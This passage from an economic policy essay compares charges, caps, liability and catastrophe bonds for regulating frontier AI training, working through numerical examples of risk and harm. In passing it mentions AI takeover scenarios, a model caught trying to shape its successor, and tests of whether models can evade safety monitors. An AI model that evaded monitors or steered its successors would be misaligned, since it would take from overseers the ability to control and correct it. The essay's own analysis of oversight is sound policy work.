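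### When the developer privately thinks the danger is small

All four designs charge before any harm occurs. The alternative is to make developers pay for damage afterwards, and Guerreiro and colleagues explain why neither approach is enough when developers are more optimistic than everyone else.

In the model, a developer has a finished algorithm and two periods in which to release it. In the first period, the developer can release it to everyone or only to a limited group of users. The limited release is called beta testing, a term that also covers paying experts to look for flaws, and it may reveal how harmful the algorithm is. In the second period, the developer either releases the algorithm in full or withdraws it. The developer and the public hold different beliefs about the danger, and the model assumes that both are stubborn about them.

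Charging for actual damage works if everyone agrees about the risk, because the developer then expects to pay the full expected damage. But suppose releasing an algorithm is worth $5 billion, and the regulator thinks it has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, while the developer thinks the chance is 0.1 percent. The regulator expects $10 billion of damage, but the developer expects to pay only $1 billion and so releases it. A developer certain that the algorithm was harmless would release it whatever the penalty.

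The judgment-proof problem makes this worse. If the developer can pay at most its revenue of, say, $5 billion, then it expects to pay only $50 million even if it accepts the regulator's 1 percent estimate.

A charge set in advance at the regulator's own estimate, $10 billion in this example, would stop the release whatever the developer believed. (The model requires a small correction because the developer, as a member of the public, also suffers from the harm.) But the advance charge fails at the testing stage. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it is too keen to run the test.

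Suppose a test would do $2 billion of expected damage, and a good result would lead to a release worth $5 billion after all charges. The regulator thinks a good result has a 30 percent chance, so it values the test at $1.5 billion, less than the damage. The developer thinks the chance is 90 percent, values the test at $4.5 billion, and willingly pays a charge equal to the $2 billion of damage.

The model shows how far this can go. If a test on n users is informative with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer, the best size for the test is

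n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ. N is the population and Λ is the expected benefit of learning divided by the cost of exposing one more user now. When α is ½, the best size rises with the square of Λ. A developer who is three times as hopeful about the eventual release will therefore want to test on nine times as many people.

In principle, the regulator could set a higher advance charge for more optimistic developers, but developers would then understate their optimism. The best single rate for all developers is a compromise between the more and less optimistic ones, and it generally leaves the tests the wrong size.

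Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator decide directly. It approves a low-risk algorithm at once, and otherwise orders a test with a maximum size and then approves or withdraws the algorithm based on the results. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome without anyone having to know what the developer thinks. They acknowledge in a footnote that a tax with a sudden jump could do the same, for instance one that takes all the revenue of a developer who departs from the efficient plan. A tax with a large enough jump is effectively a rule, so their result is mainly an argument against taxes proportional to use.

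The model fits the release of an AI system better than its training. It assumes that a limited test does limited harm and that the regulator can reverse a release. Neither assumption holds for the step hazard of a frontier run, which arises as soon as the AI system exists. The nearest equivalent for training is to require a smaller run with the same methods and test the result before deciding on the full run. That would help if danger grew smoothly with scale, but much less if it appeared suddenly between the two sizes.

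### Is this a tax on an input?

Economists have a general objection to taxing what businesses use to make other things. Albrecht bases it on Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's result that a government that needs money should tax final consumption and not production, because a tax on inputs makes the economy produce less from the same resources. A tax on compute would raise costs in drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, which all use it. Data centres are also capital, and Albrecht argues that capital taxes discourage investment and end up lowering wages.

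This is a strong argument against taxing compute to raise money. It doesn't apply to a charge for danger, because the Diamond–Mirrlees argument depends on prices already reflecting the costs of production. A run that adds $465 billion of expected damage that nobody pays for is already distorting production. Korinek and Lockwood also object to taxing compute for revenue, but they list taxes on negative externalities among the sound principles of taxation and say that these taxes can increase efficiency, though they raise only limited sums. Low revenue is not a drawback for a corrective charge, since its purpose is to prevent dangerous runs, and it raises nothing from a run it stops.

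Waiting to tax the final product would not help either, because a model can be dangerous even if its developer never sells it. Faivre and Cen argue more generally that when harm arises in production and is hard to reverse, the charge should fall on the upstream activity.

The price of drug discovery also need not rise much, because a charge for training is a one-time cost. It affects whether a developer builds the model but doesn't raise the cost of each query afterwards, though a charge for the continuing danger of use could. A company that trains its own small model to detect fraud would owe almost nothing.

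Albrecht's practical objections carry more weight. One is that nobody can define taxable compute. A graphics chip may be training a language model or drawing a video game, and every exemption attracts lobbyists. The problem looks manageable for a handful of frontier companies. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing in chip-hours, along with the type of work, user, model and data, and then separate research that improves capabilities from everything else. In one of their illustrative disclosures, such research takes 66 percent of the company's compute. They don't think the basic version would withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. That is small compared with the other uncertainties in the charge. A regulator could use the logs to identify which work to assess,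 but not to determine how dangerous it was.

The other practical objection is that training can move abroad. Albrecht suggests it could go to Canada or the Gulf states, and Mowshowitz asks why China would agree to a prohibitive tax. Mowshowitz does see an advantage in charging for training, which is that when a company offers a model for use, the authorities can ask whether anyone paid the charge on it. That would deter only developers who need the home market, and a catastrophe that began abroad could do just as much harm at home. If a developer can move a run abroad for $3 billion and sell the model outside the home market, a regulator acting alone who charges more than that will neither collect the charge nor prevent the run.

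## When a limit works better than a price

A regulator can charge for training and let developers decide how much of it to do, or set a limit and charge nothing. If the regulator knew exactly what training was worth to developers, the choice wouldn't matter, because for every limit there is a price that would make developers stop at the same point. In practice, the regulator has to guess. If it guesses wrong, developers facing a price will train more or less than it intended, while developers facing a limit will give up more or less value than it intended.

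The economist Martin Weitzman worked out which mistake costs more in *Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper. Suppose the value of the next unit of training falls by b with each extra unit, the harm it does rises by d, and the regulator's error about the value has variance σ². The expected gain from using the best price instead of the best limit is

advantage of the price = σ²(b − d) / (2b²).

If harm steepens faster than value falls, d exceeds b, the advantage is negative, and the limit is better.

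To see where the formula comes from, suppose training is worth θ more per unit than the regulator expected. The amount of training stays the same under a limit, but under a price developers train θ/b more units. Those units are worth θ²/b more in total than the regulator expected, but each one widens the gap between harm and value by b + d, which adds up to a loss of ½(b + d)(θ/b)². Subtracting this loss from the gain leaves θ²(b − d)/(2b²), and averaging over possible errors replaces θ² with σ².

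Suppose the regulator expects 10 units of training to be best, because it estimates that the next unit would then be worth $10 billion and do $10 billion of expected harm. Each unit is worth $1 billion less than the one before, and the regulator's estimate of a unit's value is equally likely to be $2 billion too high or too low. A price of $10 billion a unit then leads to either 8 or 12 units of training. The losses below are the same whether the estimate is too high or too low.

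| | Harm steepens by $3 billion a unit | Harm steepens by $0.33 billion a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount, if the value is $2 billion higher | 10.5 units | 11.5 units |
| Loss from a limit of 10 units | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Loss from a price of $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.17 billion |

The mistaken price does nine times as much damage as the mistaken limit when marginal harm rises quickly, and a ninth as much when it rises slowly.

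Errors about harm don't appear in the formula because a regulator who overestimates harm sets the price too high or the limit too low, and loses the same amount either way. They matter when the regulator tends to underestimate or overestimate value and harm together. This seems likely for AI because an unexpectedly capable model is probably both more profitable and more dangerous. A price then lets developers expand when they should hold back, and its advantage over a limit falls by the covariance of the two errors divided by b. If harm in the right-hand column were $1.5 billion a unit higher whenever value was $2 billion higher, and lower by the same amount whenever value was lower, the price's advantage of $1.33 billion would become a disadvantage of $1.67 billion.

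Kaplow and Shavell's tax schedule is a serious challenge to this argument. Weitzman compares a single price per unit with a single limit, but a tax schedule that rose with the harm would lead developers to the best amount in both columns. Steeply rising harm is therefore a reason to prefer a limit only if the regulator can't set the schedule well or can't collect the tax. A $400 billion charge that no company could pay would work as a limit.

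### Where the comparison strains

In the table, allowing two units too many causes the same loss as allowing two too few. The losses are no longer equal when harm is irreversible, because a regulator can loosen a strict limit next year but cannot undo a catastrophe. Suppose a run is worth $40 billion and has a 3 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. Going ahead now gains $10 billion in expectation. If waiting a year would reduce the run's value by $4 billion but allow a test that revealed whether it was dangerous, waiting would gain about $35 billion in expectation. A developer who expected the charge to disappear after a good result would also choose to wait. A developer racing a rival might not, but a temporary limit would require it to.

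A price can work better than a limit even when harm may jump sharply at an unknown threshold, because d describes expected harm. Under the even prior, every unit is equally likely to contain the threshold, so d is zero and, by the formula, a price works better. Under the doubling prior, the danger per unit falls as training advances, which strengthens the case for a price.

Evidence about where the threshold lies can reverse this. If tests place it between 20 and 24 units, the first 20 units add no expected harm and each of the next four adds a quarter of the total loss. A limit at 20 is then far safer than a price that depends on guessing what the twenty-first unit is worth. Steepness therefore supports a hard limit mostly after tests have narrowed down where the threshold is, and until then irreversibility is the better argument for one.

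A limit also has to apply to whatever causes the harm. Suppose a regulator caps training at 20 units of compute in the S-curve example, but cannot tell whether algorithms have stayed the same or improved enough to make each unit as effective as three of today's. The probability of catastrophe at the cap would be 0.8 percent in the first case and 18 percent in the second. A price per operation has the same flaw, but people are less likely to mistake it for a guarantee.

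A limit can apply to every developer at once, an advantage that Weitzman's comparison leaves out. In the earlier example, such a limit would stop the three developers from making runs that each one's correct charge allows but that they should not make as a group.

### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project's best guess at the ideal regime is a limit on risk itself, for instance that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Its August 2026 proposals include simpler limits: a temporary pause, a requirement that companies devote, say, 70 percent of compute to customers and 25 percent to safety work they publish, and a rule that companies may do AI research only with models at least nine months old.

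Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk over an upcoming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure after it happens.

The 1 percent comes from the worked example in which such a regime lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent. A probability of 40 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.17 for each of three companies, and a company running a 1 percent risk every month reaches 0.17 in about 17 months. The AI Futures Project doesn't give the number of months behind its figure, but 17 is close to the 18 that this stage would take at full speed. If the regime stretched the stage to 30 months, three companies at 1 percent a month would reach a total risk of about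 60 percent, and keeping the total at 40 percent would require an average of 0.57 percent a month per company.

The number of companies matters too. A fourth company with the same allowance would raise the 17-month total from 40 percent to about 50.

The 1 percent is an average, and the AI Futures Project would set the cap higher because the early months may carry less risk than the later ones. If a quarter of the cumulative hazard fell in the first 12 of 18 months, each company would run a risk of about 0.35 percent a month in that period and 2.1 percent a month in the last six, so the cap would have to be at least 2.1 percent. But if the companies ran that much risk from the first month, the total risk would be 68 percent. A budget for cumulative hazard would avoid this, since a company that took less risk early on could take more later without changing the total.

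Even an average risk of 1 percent a month is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project compares it with the US aviation rule that limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate, for a far worse outcome. Yet the group thinks companies might find even 1 percent extremely difficult to achieve.

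The cap rewards the right kind of caution. A company could comply by using a safer algorithm that was ten times less efficient, or by withdrawing a model it had caught trying to shape its successor. Neither step would help it comply with a limit on research compute.

The group mostly doubts whether competent assessors exist, whether the government would listen to them, and whether they would resist pressure from companies to find little risk. The METR assessment report that the group cites as a precedent contains no quantitative risk estimates. A hostile or corrupt government could also use a subjective estimate to punish one company or protect another, whereas a false report of compute can at least be checked.

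Two of the doubts would remain even with perfect assessors. One is that a monthly estimate gives companies little reason to do research that takes years to produce results, and may miss harm that passes through other companies, such as a rival that steals a model or trains on its outputs. The other is that it is hard to say when an irreversible takeover has happened. If the marker is a billion deaths, governments may have lost the power to intervene long before it is reached. An earlier marker, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, would be harder to agree on.

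### A cap and a deadline together

A regulator might want to promise both that AI will stay below some level of danger and that development will not fall far behind a rival country's. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests whether both promises can hold. Gan sets the ceiling at a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6 percent each. The deadline requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if the US stopped.

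Gan asks how far the true productivity of safety research could fall below the value fitted to the AI Futures Project's figures before the promises no longer held.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If the lab put all its compute into safety research, 20 times the usual amount, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast because of diminishing returns. At that rate, with the fitted productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value, the lab can't keep both promises under any plan.

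This bound is generous to the regulator, because a lab that spent all 30 months on safety research would never build the final model. Gan therefore constructs a plan in which the lab does build it. For a year, the lab devotes all its compute to safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the full-speed path a year late with an eighth of its compute instead of half. The other seven eighths go to safety research. The plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results leave the question open.

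At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers get no AI services for the first 30 months, but full-speed service then resumes with much better models and far more compute, so over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of the services.

Customers would lose less under the promises if there were better evidence about how productive safety research is. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the lab could spend 7.5 months on safety research alone and then give customers 39 percent of its compute. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year value, though still about half of the value over the first two years. At the fitted productivity, this less strict plan leaves an 8 percent risk, compared with 2 percent under the stricter one.

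These risks are low mostly because of the research. The ceiling itself guarantees very little. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be about 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly.

Gan draws a parallel with Weitzman because each rule fixes one outcome and leaves another uncertain. Fixed shares of compute make the dates certain but not the level of danger. With a ceiling on danger, the dates are uncertain instead. A lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling falls 25 months behind if research is half as productive as the fitted value, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive.

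The ceiling's effect is also less certain. Gan modeled ten ways safety research might work and tuned each rule to cause a year's delay. Minimum shares for customers and safety research lowered the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, while the ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. The ceiling can raise the total probability of catastrophe because it delays labs late, when the models in use are already dangerous. A lab that spends long enough just below a monthly cap can accumulate more risk than one that moves past it quickly.

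The year-of-research plan also relies on early safety knowledge keeping its full value. If half of that value were later lost, the plan would need higher productivity than the fitted estimate.

### Common limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit that doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability. Under his "common limits", developers would commit not to go beyond a certain level, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as finding a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, so at the pace METR measured after February, OpenAI would reach those losses in five or six months.

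A limit tied to a milestone suits irreversible harm because it loosens when there is a reason to loosen it. The difficulty is that the measure, loss per token, isn't directly comparable across models. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80, one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 0.80 and one that splits it into 125 scores 0.64. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, and dividing by characters instead of tokens would presumably remove most of the difference.

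*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's central objection that loss tends to set "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound." A safety limit needs an upper bound on capabilities. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the post, also lists worries about manipulation and a shift to reinforcement learning.

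Kaplan supports some form of common limits to keep AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. Faisal reports that the counterproposal has three parts: a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working within the companies would verify the results. The counterproposal fits with a suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that labs wait a set number of days after training before using their strongest new models for AI research.

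The evasion test seems the most useful of the three for setting a limit, because it checks for a specific way control could fail. With a capability score, somebody still has to decide which score is dangerous.

A limit on finished models also lets researchers accumulate better algorithms, which a rival might steal and a company could use all at once when the limit lifts. Larsen and colleagues call this unused knowledge an overhang. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, developers could get about 2.4 times as much from the same compute when a six-month limit ended. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

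They favour the proposal anyway, because an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the later burst of progress does more damage than the extra time prevents, and because companies can amend a flawed standard. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted algorithmic research. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman is more critical and argues that limiting the compute available for AI research would work better than limiting the models it produces. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.

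### Legal thresholds for compute

Developers can usually cross a legal threshold measured in operations, unlike a true limit. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk and gives its provider extra duties. A regulator would be mistaken to rely on this threshold to hold risk down.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. Officials can measure compute easily and forecast it before training begins, but it is a very poor guide to risk. A model's capabilities are a better guide, and an estimate of the risk itself would in theory be best. Because such estimates are still unreliable, the paper advises companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would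 push risk above that level, and base most decisions on tests for those capabilities.

They therefore disagree with the AI Futures Project, because they would let a risk estimate inform a decision but not settle it, as a binding 1 percent cap would. They acknowledge that a cap fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk it is already running. But the cap also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

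Other industries do use such numbers. In the UK, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. A company running a 1 percent risk each month would have about an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, which is over a thousand times higher. But nuclear engineers can draw on long experience of how reactors and their parts fail. The evidence on AI risk is still mostly expert opinion, so the 2024 advice continues to look sensible.

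### Can courts and insurers find the price?

Liability is attractive because a developer who would have to pay for a catastrophe faces the marginal price even if no official has calculated it.

The judgment-proof problem undoes this. If a run adds a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss, a developer with assets of $200 billion expects to pay $2 billion instead of $10 billion. Suppose the law makes four rivals of the same size jointly liable for the remainder, as the Lawfare article mentioned at the beginning proposes. The victims could then recover the full $1 trillion, but the developer deciding whether to train would still expect to pay only a fifth of the expected loss, with the other $8 billion falling on its rivals. Joint liability would affect safety mainly by giving the rivals a strong reason to inspect one another and press for rules.

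Insurance could in principle do better, since an insurer that set a premium before each run would put its own money behind the estimate. But insurers price risks from records of past losses, and none exist here. Lutfalla and Fer, in *Why AI losses have no natural insurer*, compare AI with cyberattacks, which insurers also struggled to price. It is much less clear what counts as an AI loss than it was for cyberattacks, which at least involved a recognisable event such as data theft or a ransom demand. A large enough AI loss could also exceed the capital of any single insurer.

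*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a January 2026 commentary by Reti and Weil in AI Frontiers, suggests catastrophe bonds instead. Insurers already use these to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The AI developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurs, the money goes to cover the losses, and the investors lose it.

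Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want a yearly return of 10 to 14 percent, enough to cover that loss plus four to six times as much again. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which might grow to $3 billion to $5 billion. The return would also depend on an independent index of each lab's safety practices, so safer labs would pay less.

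The payout terms must define what counts as a disaster. Court rulings are accurate but slow. Basing payment on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, would release the money faster, provided the event indicated a catastrophe. Payment could also depend on industry-wide AI losses, which avoids disputes over whose model was responsible but gives each lab less reason to be careful.

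The bonds would be far too small as a charge. If a disaster had a 2 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, the expected damage would be $20 billion a year, 400 times the $50 million the labs would pay.

The bonds might be more useful as a source of information. Suppose investors demand a return of five times the expected loss, and that return rises from 10 to 15 percent when a lab announces a run. A regulator could infer that investors think the run adds one percentage point of risk, and charge $10 billion for it. But investors might ask for 14 percent only because they had become more nervous about an unfamiliar risk, and the regulator would then wrongly infer 0.8 points of added risk and charge $8 billion. The bonds also can't price extinction, since no investor would be alive to be paid or to suffer the loss. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that safety incentives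 from smaller disasters would also make the worst ones less likely. That may well be true, but it doesn't provide a price for the worst ones.

### Charging below a limit

A regulator can also combine a price with a limit. Suppose each of the first 20 units of training causes $10 billion of expected harm, and each later unit causes $100 billion. Each unit is worth $1 billion less than the one before, but the regulator doesn't know whether the value starts at $18 billion, $26 billion or $34 billion. The table gives the amount of training under each rule and the loss compared with the best amount.

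| Value of the first unit | Best amount | Price of $10 billion | Limit of 20 units | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 billion | 8 units | 8, no loss | 18, $50 billion | 8, no loss |
| $26 billion | 16 units | 16, no loss | 20, $8 billion | 16, no loss |
| $34 billion | 20 units | 24, $352 billion | 20, no loss | 20, no loss |

The price stops runs that are worth less than the harm they do, and the limit matters only when developers are more eager than the regulator expected. The combination works perfectly here because the regulator knows where the harm jumps. If the jump came at 15 units and the limit stayed at 20, the loss could reach $418 billion.

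A charge could also be added to the 1 percent cap, which by itself gives a company at 0.9 percent no reason to get down to 0.2 percent. If the company also owed $10 billion a month for each percentage point of risk, it would save $7 billion a month by doing so. With the charge alone, however, a company whose progress was worth $50 billion a month could pay $30 billion a month and run a 3 percent risk.

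Basing the charge and the limit on the same estimate would be a mistake, because an assessor who badly underestimated a company's risk would then set the charge too low and also let the company past the limit. The limit could instead depend on a test of whether a model can evade its monitors, while the charge depends on assessed risk. A legal threshold for compute could exempt small developers from both.

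The regulator could also limit the industry's total and auction shares of it. A fourth company would then have to buy its allowance from the same three percentage points a month, so the total would not rise. The auction price would show how much taking the risk was worth to developers, but not how much harm it caused. If a percentage point sold for $4 billion but caused $10 billion of expected damage, the regulator would know the limit was too loose.
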